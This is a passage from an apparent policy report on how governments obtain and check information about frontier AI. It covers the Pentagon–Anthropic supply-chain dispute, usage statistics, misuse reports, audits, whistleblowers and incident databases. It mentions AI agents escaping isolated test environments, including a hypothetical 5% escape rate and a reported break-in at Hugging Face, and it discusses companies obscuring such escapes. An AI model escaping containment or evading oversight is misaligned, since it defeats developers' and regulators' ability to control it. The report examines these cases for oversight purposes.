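That ban grew out of a two-year agreement, worth up to $200 million, that the Pentagon gave Anthropic in July 2025. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms of use allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see how the military used the model.

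In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic began discussing a new use of Claude, on a platform for the whole department. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

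Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on the 27th to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on the 26th. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Pentagon then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and prohibited other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

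The original agreement was small for Anthropic. Its $200 million over two years averages $25 million a quarter, or about 0.15% of the $16.8 billion that Mowshowitz gives as the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The ban on contractors was a much larger threat, because many Pentagon suppliers also buy AI for other work. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

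The government argued that the military cannot depend on a company that might "pull the plug" because of its views. It said that elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and that a commander should not have to check a supplier's terms of use first. Officials also said they could not trust Anthropic to protect the integrity of its models. The label has a practical justification too. Other contractors build Claude into their products, so the Pentagon could stop buying from Anthropic and still rely on Claude.

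Anthropic replied that it knew its model's weaknesses and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not foresee when they wrote existing laws. It accepted that the military makes military decisions, and it repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. Anthropic believed the government was punishing it for speaking out.

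Anthropic challenged the label in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled largely in its favour. The court found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had denied it a fair chance to respond, and had gone beyond what the first law allowed. It noted that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security only days before he declared it a threat. But it also said the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

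The federal appeals court in Washington, which heard the case under the second law, had refused in April to suspend the label. It weighed possible financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the military gets AI during a conflict. At the May hearing, two of the three judges questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The Yale Journal on Regulation reported that the judges also asked both sides about the "black box" nature of Anthropic's model.

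On 25 September the same court upheld the label by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude was a security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It held that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of a new technology and had not violated the law or the Constitution.

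The two rulings cover different laws, so the California decision does not remove the label that the Washington court upheld. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to the request, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

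The government had a reasonable case for ending the contract. A customer may insist on a product without restrictions, and Hegseth said that other vendors had not raised the same concerns. The claim that Anthropic might sabotage its own model was much weaker. The Pentagon's four-page justification relied on Anthropic having secret access to Claude after delivery. The government later backed away from that claim, and the California court found it undisputed that Anthropic had no such access.

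The dispute shows how quickly the government can ban a supplier it had trusted. Anthropic had received a top-secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon had recorded no supply-chain concern about it before March 2026. Other AI companies now know that a disagreement over contract terms can put their business with every defence contractor at risk.

The dispute is weaker evidence of whether companies will give governments information, because the two sides were fighting over how the military could use Claude. Still, being a customer had not given the Pentagon a sound understanding of the product. After it had used Claude for about two years, its official case for the ban rested on an error about who could access the model.

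The break also discourages suppliers from telling the military when they think a product is unfit for a task, which a military buyer needs to know. Amodei told the Pentagon in January that Anthropic's proposed limits came from its knowledge of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The other vendors may have stayed silent because their models were more reliable or because they had fewer objections. Since February, a vendor that shares Anthropic's doubts has also had a reason to keep them to itself.

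Anthropic's legal duties to report did not depend on its Pentagon contract, so it still had to send California its summaries of risk from internal use after the Pentagon cancelled its business. A government that relies on buying information could get some of the same protection by writing contracts that require companies to keep reporting incidents for a year or two after the contract ends. It could also have tests paid for by a separate agency that does not use the model in its own operations and has no dispute with the company over terms of use.

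## Information on how AI is used

California, New York and Illinois require frontier developers to report serious incidents, but none requires a developer to disclose how many people use its models or what they use them for. In the EU, a statistical office can sometimes demand company data under the Data Act, but the European Commission has proposed limiting that power to emergencies. Most of what officials know about usage therefore comes from studies that AI companies choose to publish. The companies could stop publishing them at any time, as Apple and Google did with their mobility reports.

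Legislators had reasons to start with other kinds of information. The state laws aim to prevent catastrophes, and most conversations with a chatbot are harmless. Usage figures also have commercial value. A breakdown by industry could show competitors where the gaps in the market are, as Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop point out in *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024). The figures also come from private conversations, which a government should be slow to collect.

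### Why tests before release are not enough

A test shows how a model handles the tasks a tester sets, but the harm a model does also depends on who uses it, for what and how widely. For example, 50 employers might screen job applications with models that each wrongly reject 2% of good candidates. If the employers use different models, a good candidate rejected by one will probably do better at the next. If they use the same model, all 50 may reject the same candidates. The test result is 2% in both cases, so an official would need usage information to tell them apart.

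Testers also have to know what to look for, but Anthropic argues that analyzing real conversations can reveal uses nobody thought to ask about. Researchers at Stanford University found that more than half of a sample of Claude conversations from April and May 2026 involved people delegating "consequential" tasks, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

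### How conversations become counts

A developer's logs can show what a user asked, what the model answered, when, in which country and on which subscription plan. They have gaps, especially for business use. For some business customers, OpenAI keeps no prompts or answers once it has processed a request, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse*. Some firms also build their own products on a developer's model and deal with the users themselves. Duolingo, for example, built a language-learning product on OpenAI's GPT-4.

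Where logs exist, a company can study them without its researchers reading anyone's conversations. Anthropic's tool for this is called Anthropic Insights (formerly Clio). Suppose a justice ministry wanted to know what legal problems people bring to Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes steps that would work like this:

1. A researcher writes a question, such as "What legal problem is this person asking about?"
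2. The tool draws a sample of conversations. Claude reads each one and writes a short answer, such as "landlord has kept the deposit".
3. Software groups answers with similar meanings.
4. Claude writes a name and description for each group, such as "disputes between tenants and landlords".
5. The tool drops any group with too few conversations or accounts.
6. Staff check the remaining descriptions for anything that might identify a user.

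The researcher receives the descriptions and the number of conversations in each group. For a multiple-choice question, the tool simply counts the answers.

The accuracy of the counts depends on Claude's judgment. When Anthropic checked an early version by hand, about 3% of conversations did not clearly fit the description of their group. But that check covered only topics, which are easier to judge than a user's mood or a model's misbehaviour. Claude will find a problem in every conversation if the question asks for one. It also tends to exaggerate, and may describe ordinary help with a contract as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore warns against using these groups to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends multiple-choice questions with a "nothing notable" option instead.

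OpenAI uses a fixed set of categories. A language model gives each message one of 23 labels, which OpenAI combines into seven topics. OpenAI then adds random errors to the counts, a technique called differential privacy. The technique limits how much any one message can affect the published figures:

P(result with the message) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it) + δ

Here P is the probability of publishing a given result, δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions, and a smaller ε means more privacy. In its first release, OpenAI set ε at 2, so one message could make a result at most about 7.4 times as likely. That guarantee applied to single messages, so it was weaker for someone who had sent hundreds of messages about the same illness. For July to September 2026, OpenAI set ε at 1, which lowers the limit to about 2.7 times, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its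 top spot* (2026).

The random errors matter most for small groups. An error of 30 messages would make no visible difference to a topic with 300,000 messages but would change a group of 150 by a fifth. A ministry could trust the national trend in a large country more than the figures for one topic in a small one. OpenAI leaves out groups of 100 or fewer.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI publish

Anthropic (2026) released the latest edition of its Economic Index in June. The previous edition used one million conversations from February, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. For the June edition, Anthropic sampled conversations continuously, so it could follow usage by the hour. About 35% of weekday conversations and just under 50% of weekend conversations were about personal matters. Questions about tax were eight times as common just before the US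 filing deadline as on an average day in May.

For a labour ministry, the most useful finding may be how much work people hand over to Claude. People writing a blog post or article with Claude in an ordinary chat typically went back and forth 13 times, while those using Claude Code, which lets the model work more independently, typically gave a single instruction. But the Index gives percentages without totals, so the ministry could not work out how many articles people had delegated this way.

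Anthropic also surveyed users and linked the answers of about 9,700 of them to samples of their conversations. One in ten thought they were likely to lose their own job within a year. More than a third put the chance of a junior colleague losing theirs above 60%. About 30% of respondents worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of US employees, and only 12% were women. Their answers are therefore a poor basis for planning retraining for workers in other occupations, such as bookkeepers.

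Anthropic followed in November with a narrower study of 207,049 sessions by researchers. Data analysis accounted for 33.7% of them, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis*.

OpenAI publishes a data set called Signals. Version 3.0, released on 26 October 2026, covers one million messages a month from July 2024 to September 2026. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the share of messages related to work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% over that period. The share for programming, mathematics and data analysis fell from 13.5% to 4.6%.

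The number of work messages sent to ChatGPT has probably risen since July 2024, even though their share of all messages fell to 32.2%. If the total number of messages had tripled, work messages would have risen by 87%. They would have fallen only if the total grew by less than 60%. Growth has almost certainly been larger than that, since ChatGPT had about 700 million users in September 2025 and more than 1 billion by August 2026. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the totals, but Signals gives only shares and rankings. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), for example, ranks countries by messages per person without giving the number of messages.

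The data also leave out much of the work that people do with OpenAI's products. They exclude accounts that businesses manage for their staff, and Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers. When a company buys accounts for employees who had been using their own, the data stop covering those employees' work. OpenAI acknowledges that the data probably understate business use. The data also exclude users under 18, people who have deleted their accounts and people who have refused to let OpenAI train its models on their messages.

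A company can also change its method. For version 3.0, OpenAI raised the monthly sample from 300,000 messages to a million and revised the earlier months. A paper it published in 2025 had put the share of non-work messages above 70% by June of that year, but the new series puts it at 67.8% in September 2026. An official who compared these figures would see a fall that may be due only to the change in method.

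Even with these faults, the logs can provide information that is hard to get from a survey. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026), a study for OpenAI, found that in 43.5% of messages about occupation-specific tasks, users were asking about a task associated with an occupation other than their own. A survey that asked marketing managers only about marketing would miss the programming they now do.

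### Letting outsiders ask the questions

In these studies the company chooses the questions, but in 2026 Anthropic tried letting three outside groups choose them. Stanford's Social and Language Technologies Lab, the University of Oxford's Human Information Processing Lab and METR each designed a study, and Anthropic ran each group's questions on about 250,000 conversations. Anthropic believes these were the first public, independent studies of an AI company's own usage data (Anthropic, 2026).

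The researchers saw only grouped results and could publish findings that embarrassed Anthropic. The company could review their work for privacy, accuracy, confidential information and anything that would help people misuse Claude. It removed or altered between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study, mainly descriptions of how users had bypassed its safeguards. It also withdrew the results for one of Oxford's questions because its wording seemed to have produced misleading groups.

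That last problem is hard to avoid when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic's own staff rewrite their questions over several weeks, but the outside teams had to practise on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat includes more casual and creative writing than Claude's users produce, and some questions that worked well on it failed on the real data.

A government could use the same arrangement to ask a company its own questions, but it would have to wait months for results. The partnerships began in February, and Anthropic announced the first results in August, when two of the three teams were still working on their reports. It called the process slow and expensive to run. Anthropic paid for the analysis, chose partners it already knew, and excluded business customers, whose conversations a labour ministry would most want to study.

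### What misuse reports can show

AI companies also publish reports on people who have used their models for crime or propaganda. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups whose accounts the company had closed. A Russian group had secretly run a research centre in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. An Iranian group had invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026).

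The Russian case shows that a developer can learn things that nobody else can easily see. The centre's published work looked like real research, and much of it was. Its local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). But the people in charge used ChatGPT to write progress reports for their superiors, and these reports exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to Huo's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Neither a test before release nor a survey could have produced this information.

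OpenAI told the relevant authorities about both cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). This information is useful to a security service, but a handful of published cases is not enough to judge whether such campaigns are becoming more common. The number of reports may rise in a given year because there is more propaganda or because OpenAI hired more investigators. The campaigns' operators also had reason to exaggerate their success to their superiors.

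A single company may see only part of a campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that groups may use different companies' models at different stages of their work. If a group plans its campaign with one company's model and writes the posts with another's, both companies may notice little wrong. Officials could connect the two activities if both companies reported them, but neither company is required to do so.

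### Why estimates of adoption differ

OpenAI has published two different measures of how widely people use ChatGPT. *ChatGPT usage and adoption patterns at work* (2026) reports that over a quarter of US workers said they used ChatGPT for work in January. *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had more than 1 billion users worldwide in August, or about one person in eight.

The figures do not conflict. The January figure covers only work use by workers in a rich country, and it relies on their own reports. The August figure also covers children, retired people and countries where few people are online, and it includes people who use ChatGPT only at home. ChatGPT also gained users between January and August. Neither figure counts people who use only a rival product or shows how often someone uses ChatGPT.

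Both figures also come from a company that benefits from looking popular. Governments can get others from surveys or from firms that process payments, but these sources count different things:

| Source | What it counts | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's logs | Accounts or messages on the developer's own products | Use of rival products |
| Household survey | People who say they use AI | People who don't realise that a product contains AI |
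| Business survey | Firms that say they use AI | Staff who use their own accounts without telling anyone |
| Spending data | Firms that pay for AI tools | Free accounts, and AI included in the price of other software |

Business surveys and household surveys can give very different figures for AI use even if everyone answers correctly. Suppose a town has 90 firms of ten people and ten firms of 1,000. If all the large firms and nine of the small ones use AI, only 19% of firms use it, but those firms employ 93% of the workers. If a third of those workers use it themselves, a household survey would find that 31% of all workers do.

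The US Census Bureau already surveys businesses about AI. An official survey can cover every developer's products and include firms that don't use AI, but it takes time, and people may not remember what they used. Spending data that a government buys from a payments firm can arrive sooner, though they describe only that firm's customers. Company logs may be most useful for filling in what these sources leave out, such as which tasks people do with AI. OpenAI describes Signals as a complement to official statistics.

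### Linking usage to harm

Usage figures can show how frequent reported harms are relative to use, as mileage does for self-driving car collisions in California. Suppose a regulator receives 40 complaints that AI tools have unfairly rejected job applicants. That is one complaint per 50,000 applications if the tools screened two million, but one per 500 if they screened 20,000, in which case the regulator should probably investigate at once.

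Stein and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments collect three kinds of information and link them. Firms that run models for customers would report how much each industry and region used the models. Firms that build applications would report what people used the applications for and how far the AI could act through other tools, such as a web browser. Regulators would add information on incidents and evidence of wider effects, such as changes in employment. They compared this with the US drug regulator, which combines doctors' observations with data on the whole population and can then add a warning to a drug's label or withdraw the drug.

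Stein and colleagues suggested that governments begin by asking companies to cooperate. In Britain, payment companies already sent grouped data to the Office for National Statistics, and AI companies could do the same. But companies on good terms with the government might supply the most data, which would give officials a distorted picture. A 2017 law also lets the statistics office compel businesses to answer surveys, and Stein and colleagues saw this power as a possible model for AI.

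Since then, governments have acted mainly on incidents. Companies have supplied some other information themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026) sorts work messages into 165 activities across nearly 100 countries, which researchers can compare with other economic data. This provides some of the information on regions and uses that Stein and colleagues wanted, but only for one company's individual customers. New York's AI office has the power to add reporting requirements. It could start by asking large developers for the number of users and messages in each industry, which would reveal nothing about any individual.

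### Privacy and the limits of counts

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages. A government that could search these conversations would learn more about its citizens than it could from their phone locations, and people who feared this might stop asking for help they need. These dangers and the risk of theft are a strong argument against giving officials copies of the conversations.

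The usual reply to privacy concerns is that officials need only counts, which the company can produce without handing over anything else. Some evidence suggests that this protects people's privacy. Anthropic gave privacy researchers at Imperial College London the results of its 2026 pilot, $1,000 of credit to use Claude, and two weeks to try to identify someone. The researchers could not do so, but they worked out that one group of conversations involved a particular open-source software project. Anthropic plans to require much larger groups in future.

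But the Imperial team acted as an outsider with public information. A government also has tax files, border records and sometimes phone data, so it might recognise people an outsider could not. Counts can be dangerous even if nobody can identify an individual. A government that learned which towns had the most people asking how to organise a protest could send police there. The company could reduce this risk by refusing to break sensitive topics down by place. The law could also allow only a statistics office to ask the questions, and require it to publish them all.

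Counts of AI use can show whether use is growing, which industries depend on AI and which tasks people hand over. They cannot show whether a bookkeeper lost her job because of AI. That requires following the same people over time and comparing them with similar people whose employers did not use AI. Anthropic's studies take a new random sample each time, partly to protect privacy. A statistics office could instead ask volunteers for permission to link their AI use to their employment records, much as Anthropic linked survey responses to usage data.

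Adding up user totals from several companies double-counts people who use more than one product. If ChatGPT has 30 million users in a country and Claude has 10 million, the number of people using at least one could be anywhere from 30 to 40 million. Only a survey, or some way of matching accounts between companies, could narrow the range.

Counts are least useful for rare and deliberate harm. The tools drop small groups, so a few accounts planning a cyberattack would not appear in the results. OpenAI's Russian operators would at most have slightly raised the number of people writing reports at work. Officials need the records of particular accounts to investigate such a group or to find out which safeguard failed in an incident. They should have to persuade a judge that they have good reason to look at those accounts, as police do to get other private records.

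## Checking what companies report and acting on it

An official who receives information from an AI company has to decide whether to believe it and then what to do about it. Deciding whether to believe it takes more than checking for lies, because a company can mislead officials even when every answer it gives is true.

### How a truthful report can mislead

In *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, Ezell and Bucknall draw on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to describe four ways a company can obscure a risk. It can influence what research takes place, control who sees the results, influence how much people trust those results, and avoid recognising the risk.

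Suppose a developer must give a state a summary of the risks from a coding agent that its staff use internally. The agent breaks out of its isolated environment in 5% of attempts, though nobody knows this yet. If testers let it try ten times, the chance that it fails every time is 0.95^10, or about 60%. With 100 attempts, the chance falls to 0.6%. A developer that stops after ten attempts will therefore probably be able to report truthfully that its tests found no escapes.

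The developer could instead run the longer test, see several escapes and keep the results within a small team. Some secrecy is justified. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that some findings would help people misuse AI, but calls for better ways to tell justified secrecy from "unjustified hoarding". Anthropic redacted much of METR's evidence, saying it could speed up other developers. That reason may be sound, but outsiders can't judge it.

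If an independent researcher then found the escapes, the developer could call her test unrealistic and pay for a more reassuring study, as cigarette makers paid for statements that stressed doubt. Officials cannot ignore such objections, because the conditions of a test matter. They need someone who can judge whether the study is really flawed or the developer is making excuses.

Finally, managers can avoid words that trigger legal duties. If engineers record a model's escape as a "configuration fault", the company can argue that it never discovered a model deceiving its developer and so had no deception to report.

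SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a court might decide that the summary of the ten-attempt test was one. But an official would first have to find out how short the test was. A rule requiring developers to state the number of attempts, the test conditions and any tests they left out would make such summaries much harder to write.

### When it pays not to test

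A duty to report known risks can also make a company prefer not to know about them. Suppose a test costs $200,000 and has a 10% chance of finding a serious flaw, and fixing that flaw early would save the company $8 million. Without a reporting duty, the test is worth $800,000 on average (0.1 × $8 million), so the company runs it.

Now suppose the law requires the company to report any flaw it finds, and reporting costs it $7 million in lawsuits and delays. Finding a flaw now gains the company only $1 million, so the test is worth $100,000, less than the test costs. A company that cares only about money will skip it, so officials will receive no report and any flaw will stay in the model.

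The numbers are invented, and many developers would want to find a dangerous flaw whatever the reporting rules. But a government doesn't have to rely on developers wanting to. Ezell and Bucknall's policy options include requiring companies to run experiments and changing liability rules. If legal protection cut the cost of reporting to $3 million, the test would be worth $500,000 and the company would again choose to run it. Participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) also supported "safe harbor" protections, because companies may otherwise suppress what they learn.

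Requiring the test is more direct, since the company can no longer save money by skipping it. The law then has to define what counts as a test, or a company could comply by making, say, only ten attempts.

### What auditors can find

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors use confidential information to check developers' safety and security claims. Auditors would examine the internals of models, training processes, records of decisions and the company's allocation of computing power, and they would interview staff. Like financial auditors, they would publish their conclusions but not the confidential information behind them. Most outside assessments today rely on public information and products, which rarely reveal whether a company softened or withheld a bad result.

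Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, because an audit that mostly takes the company's word deserves less confidence than one that checks its claims. At level 1, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly assess a particular system. At level 2, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI generally and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

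Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Only at level 4 could auditors rule out significant deception by the company, so even a good audit today cannot do so. In the coding agent example, a level 1 auditor might notice that ten attempts were too few. A level 2 auditor might also learn from an engineer that the company had run a longer test. Neither could be sure that the company had shown them every log.

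Audits also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, as the company changes the model or the software around it. They want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and withdraw the finding automatically when those assumptions stop being true. Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 1 January 2028, according to *Illinois advances AI safety bill with new oversight requirements*. The bill also sets rules for auditors' access and for publishing their results, according to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker. An annual audit suits matters that change slowly, such as who can stop a release, but at the growth rate METR reports, models' time horizons could increase tenfold between audits.

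Another weakness is that a company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues would require disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard audit contracts, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and the industry. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one for auditors of American public companies.

Some of the proposal's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, organizations that would probably gain from a larger role for outside assessors. Still, the experience of embedded evaluators supports the proposal's case for firmer rules, since Apollo said that OpenAI narrowed Apollo's work after they had reached an agreement. A legal duty like Illinois's prevents a company from refusing an audit, but the law also has to define what the auditor may see.

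### Employees who raise concerns

The people who ran a test know it exists, even if an auditor doesn't. Employees may also know that a manager decided against a test or told staff how to describe a failure, which might leave no record for an auditor to find.

Speaking up can be expensive for employees. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, describe an OpenAI researcher who in 2024 risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing concerns. They said ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

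American law still has this gap. Federal law protects government employees who disclose a "substantial and specific" danger to the public, but its protections for private employees generally cover only particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, though New York's is an exception. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee who, before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, had warned a government body that the agents might escape.

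SB 53 protects some whistleblowers in California. Luskin (2025), in *California's new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections*, credits it with recognising the need for a secure channel for concerns, protecting internal reports and requiring companies to post employees' rights. But unless employees are reporting a violation of the act, they are protected only if the danger meets the act's high threshold for a catastrophic risk. The act also covers only employees whose work includes handling such risks. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that legislators narrowed eligibility late in the process and removed contractors. A product engineer or a contractor who saw the same evidence as the safety team would have to look for protection elsewhere.

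Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced a federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), that would protect private-sector AI employees who disclose a substantial and specific danger, even if nobody has broken a law. In June 2026, two of the senators proposed nearly the same protections, with contractors included, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to act.

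Retaliation would still be hard to prove under a better law. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections, and she denies the reason it gave. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, and other employees may conclude that objecting is risky.

Insiders can also be wrong or see only part of a project, so an official should treat a warning as a reason to demand documents, not as proof. Employees also can't report a flaw that nobody in the company has noticed.

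### Incident databases and victims

Public databases record some of the harms that companies leave out of their reports. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three of these databases and counted 9,001 AI incidents since 2016. They compared 1,901 of the incidents with the risks the companies involved had disclosed to American investors. In half of these cases, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. The companies had themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

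The gap was largest for harms to society. Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security weaknesses, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or democratic processes. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of harm that Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already listed as a risk. That same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%, a type of harm that Alphabet's filings did not list.

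Securities filings have to cover only what matters to investors, so these omissions do not show that companies broke the law. The share of missed incidents depends on how finely researchers divide the risks. It fell from one half to 26% when Allmendinger and colleagues counted any disclosed AI harm as a match. The filings they studied end in September 2026, before Anthropic's first filing became public.

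A public database can alert officials to whole types of harm that companies' accounts omit, but only if someone notices the harm, connects it to AI and makes it public. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting near misses, and a failure that a developer contains in its laboratory will probably never reach a public database.

People who use AI systems notice some failures that automatic monitoring misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitoring software, reported 38.3% of incidents. In California, the public can report incidents through the same portal as developers, according to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Under the law, as published by Counsel Stack, the office must review developers' reports but "may" review the public's.

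Many victims do not know they have anything to report. A woman whose chatbot tells her a lump is harmless may see a doctor six months later, and her medical record will show a late diagnosis without mentioning the chatbot. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that such harm leaves no record outside the platform, that users have no channel for reporting it and that independent researchers cannot measure it. Doctors could start to fill this gap by asking patients whether they have consulted an AI system, as they already ask about medicines.

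Victims who sue can sometimes force a company to hand over documents. Lawsuits eventually exposed what tobacco companies knew, and the companies had to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. But Bommasani and colleagues stress that this came after devastating harm to public health. Lawsuits are a good way to establish what a company knew, but they usually come too late to prevent the first injuries.

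### Measurement that needs no permission

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies' case counts missed the many infected people who never took a test. Sewage gave officials another source of information, because infected people shed traces of the virus whether or not they see a doctor. According to Mazzoli and colleagues, wastewater testing could track the virus in communities that lacked testing and detect outbreaks earlier. In Hong Kong, it produced the first evidence that the Delta variant was spreading.

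A government can measure some AI models with similar independence. It can download an open-weight model (one whose weights the developer has published), run it on its own computers and repeat a test as often as it likes. It can also train the safeguards out of its copy, so it doesn't need to ask the developer for an unprotected version. The developer cannot watch the tests or take the model back. An ordinary customer account gives officials less freedom, partly because the company may change the model between tests.

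Tests of a released model can check the company's claims about it and show what criminals could already do with it. If a free model can break into a typical hospital network, hospitals need to know, even if its developer has not reported the danger.

Outsiders still cannot test unreleased models without the developer's consent. This was true of one of the two models behind the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI had not released. Tests of public models can give officials a minimum for what the leading developers can do, but not a reliable estimate of how far ahead their internal models are.

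Officials could occasionally detect such a model by its effects. Security researchers run decoy servers, which have no legitimate users, so anyone who tries to enter one is suspect. A government network of decoys might record an agent that had escaped from a developer's test, just as Hugging Face found the intruders on its own systems. The decoys would miss an agent that never left the developer's network, and even if they recorded one, officials might not learn whose it was.

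### Getting a report to someone who can act

Mazzoli and colleagues call obtaining data the "first mile" problem and turning it into a decision the "last mile" problem. In their survey of epidemic modellers, 79% said they had used data to inform policy, but this was the modellers' own account of their influence. At a workshop Mazzoli and colleagues held in Brussels in 2024, about 50 experts from government, research and industry discussed why data had not led to action. The obstacles included officials who could not interpret the data, weak links between scientists and policymakers, and slow feedback.

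Data Stewards' *From COVID-19 to Hantavirus and Ebola*, which shares two authors with the survey, adds that critical findings stayed inside ministries, companies, hospitals and research institutes, and describes the same problem in later outbreaks. Cruise ships, for instance, record passengers' movements, ventilation and medical visits, yet outbreaks on board still reveal poor coordination. The American hospital data had a related weakness, since one state said its shortages were over by the time federal officials called.

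AI reports could stall in the same way. California sends them to its Office of Emergency Services, which also handles wildfires and earthquakes. SB 53 does not let the office order a company to stop using a dangerous model, so an alarming report would have to reach someone with other powers. The office also needs people who can tell an important report from a trivial one. Singer and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the choices California faces in implementing the law.

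Few people have the skills for this work, and AI companies want them too. One member of the group that wrote Singer and colleagues' report has since joined the emergency office, but another has joined Anthropic, and one of the report's advisers has joined OpenAI. Steady funding would help governments compete for staff. Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois legislature passes landmark AI safety bill* describes amendments under which large developers would pay fees to cover the cost of running and enforcing the state's act. The fees should not depend on how many reports a company files, because companies that report honestly would then pay more.

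An office that cannot act on a report must be able to pass it to one that can. California may share incident reports with its legislature, governor and agencies and with the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not cover the summaries of risk from internal use. The state's emergency office must limit access to those summaries to staff with "a specific need to know". The omission arguably does not forbid sharing them, but a cautious official would probably not do so. Legislators could remove the doubt by adding the summaries to the clause and requiring recipients to protect them equally well.

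Governments may also need to share information across borders. Under Article 78(5) of the EU's AI Act, the Commission and member states can exchange confidential information with countries outside the EU once they have agreed on how to protect it. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Office may receive information that would help protect people in the United States. This could include facts about American companies that American officials lack, because Europe requires fuller incident reports than California does. Governments should negotiate these confidentiality agreements in advance, because doing so during an emergency would waste days.

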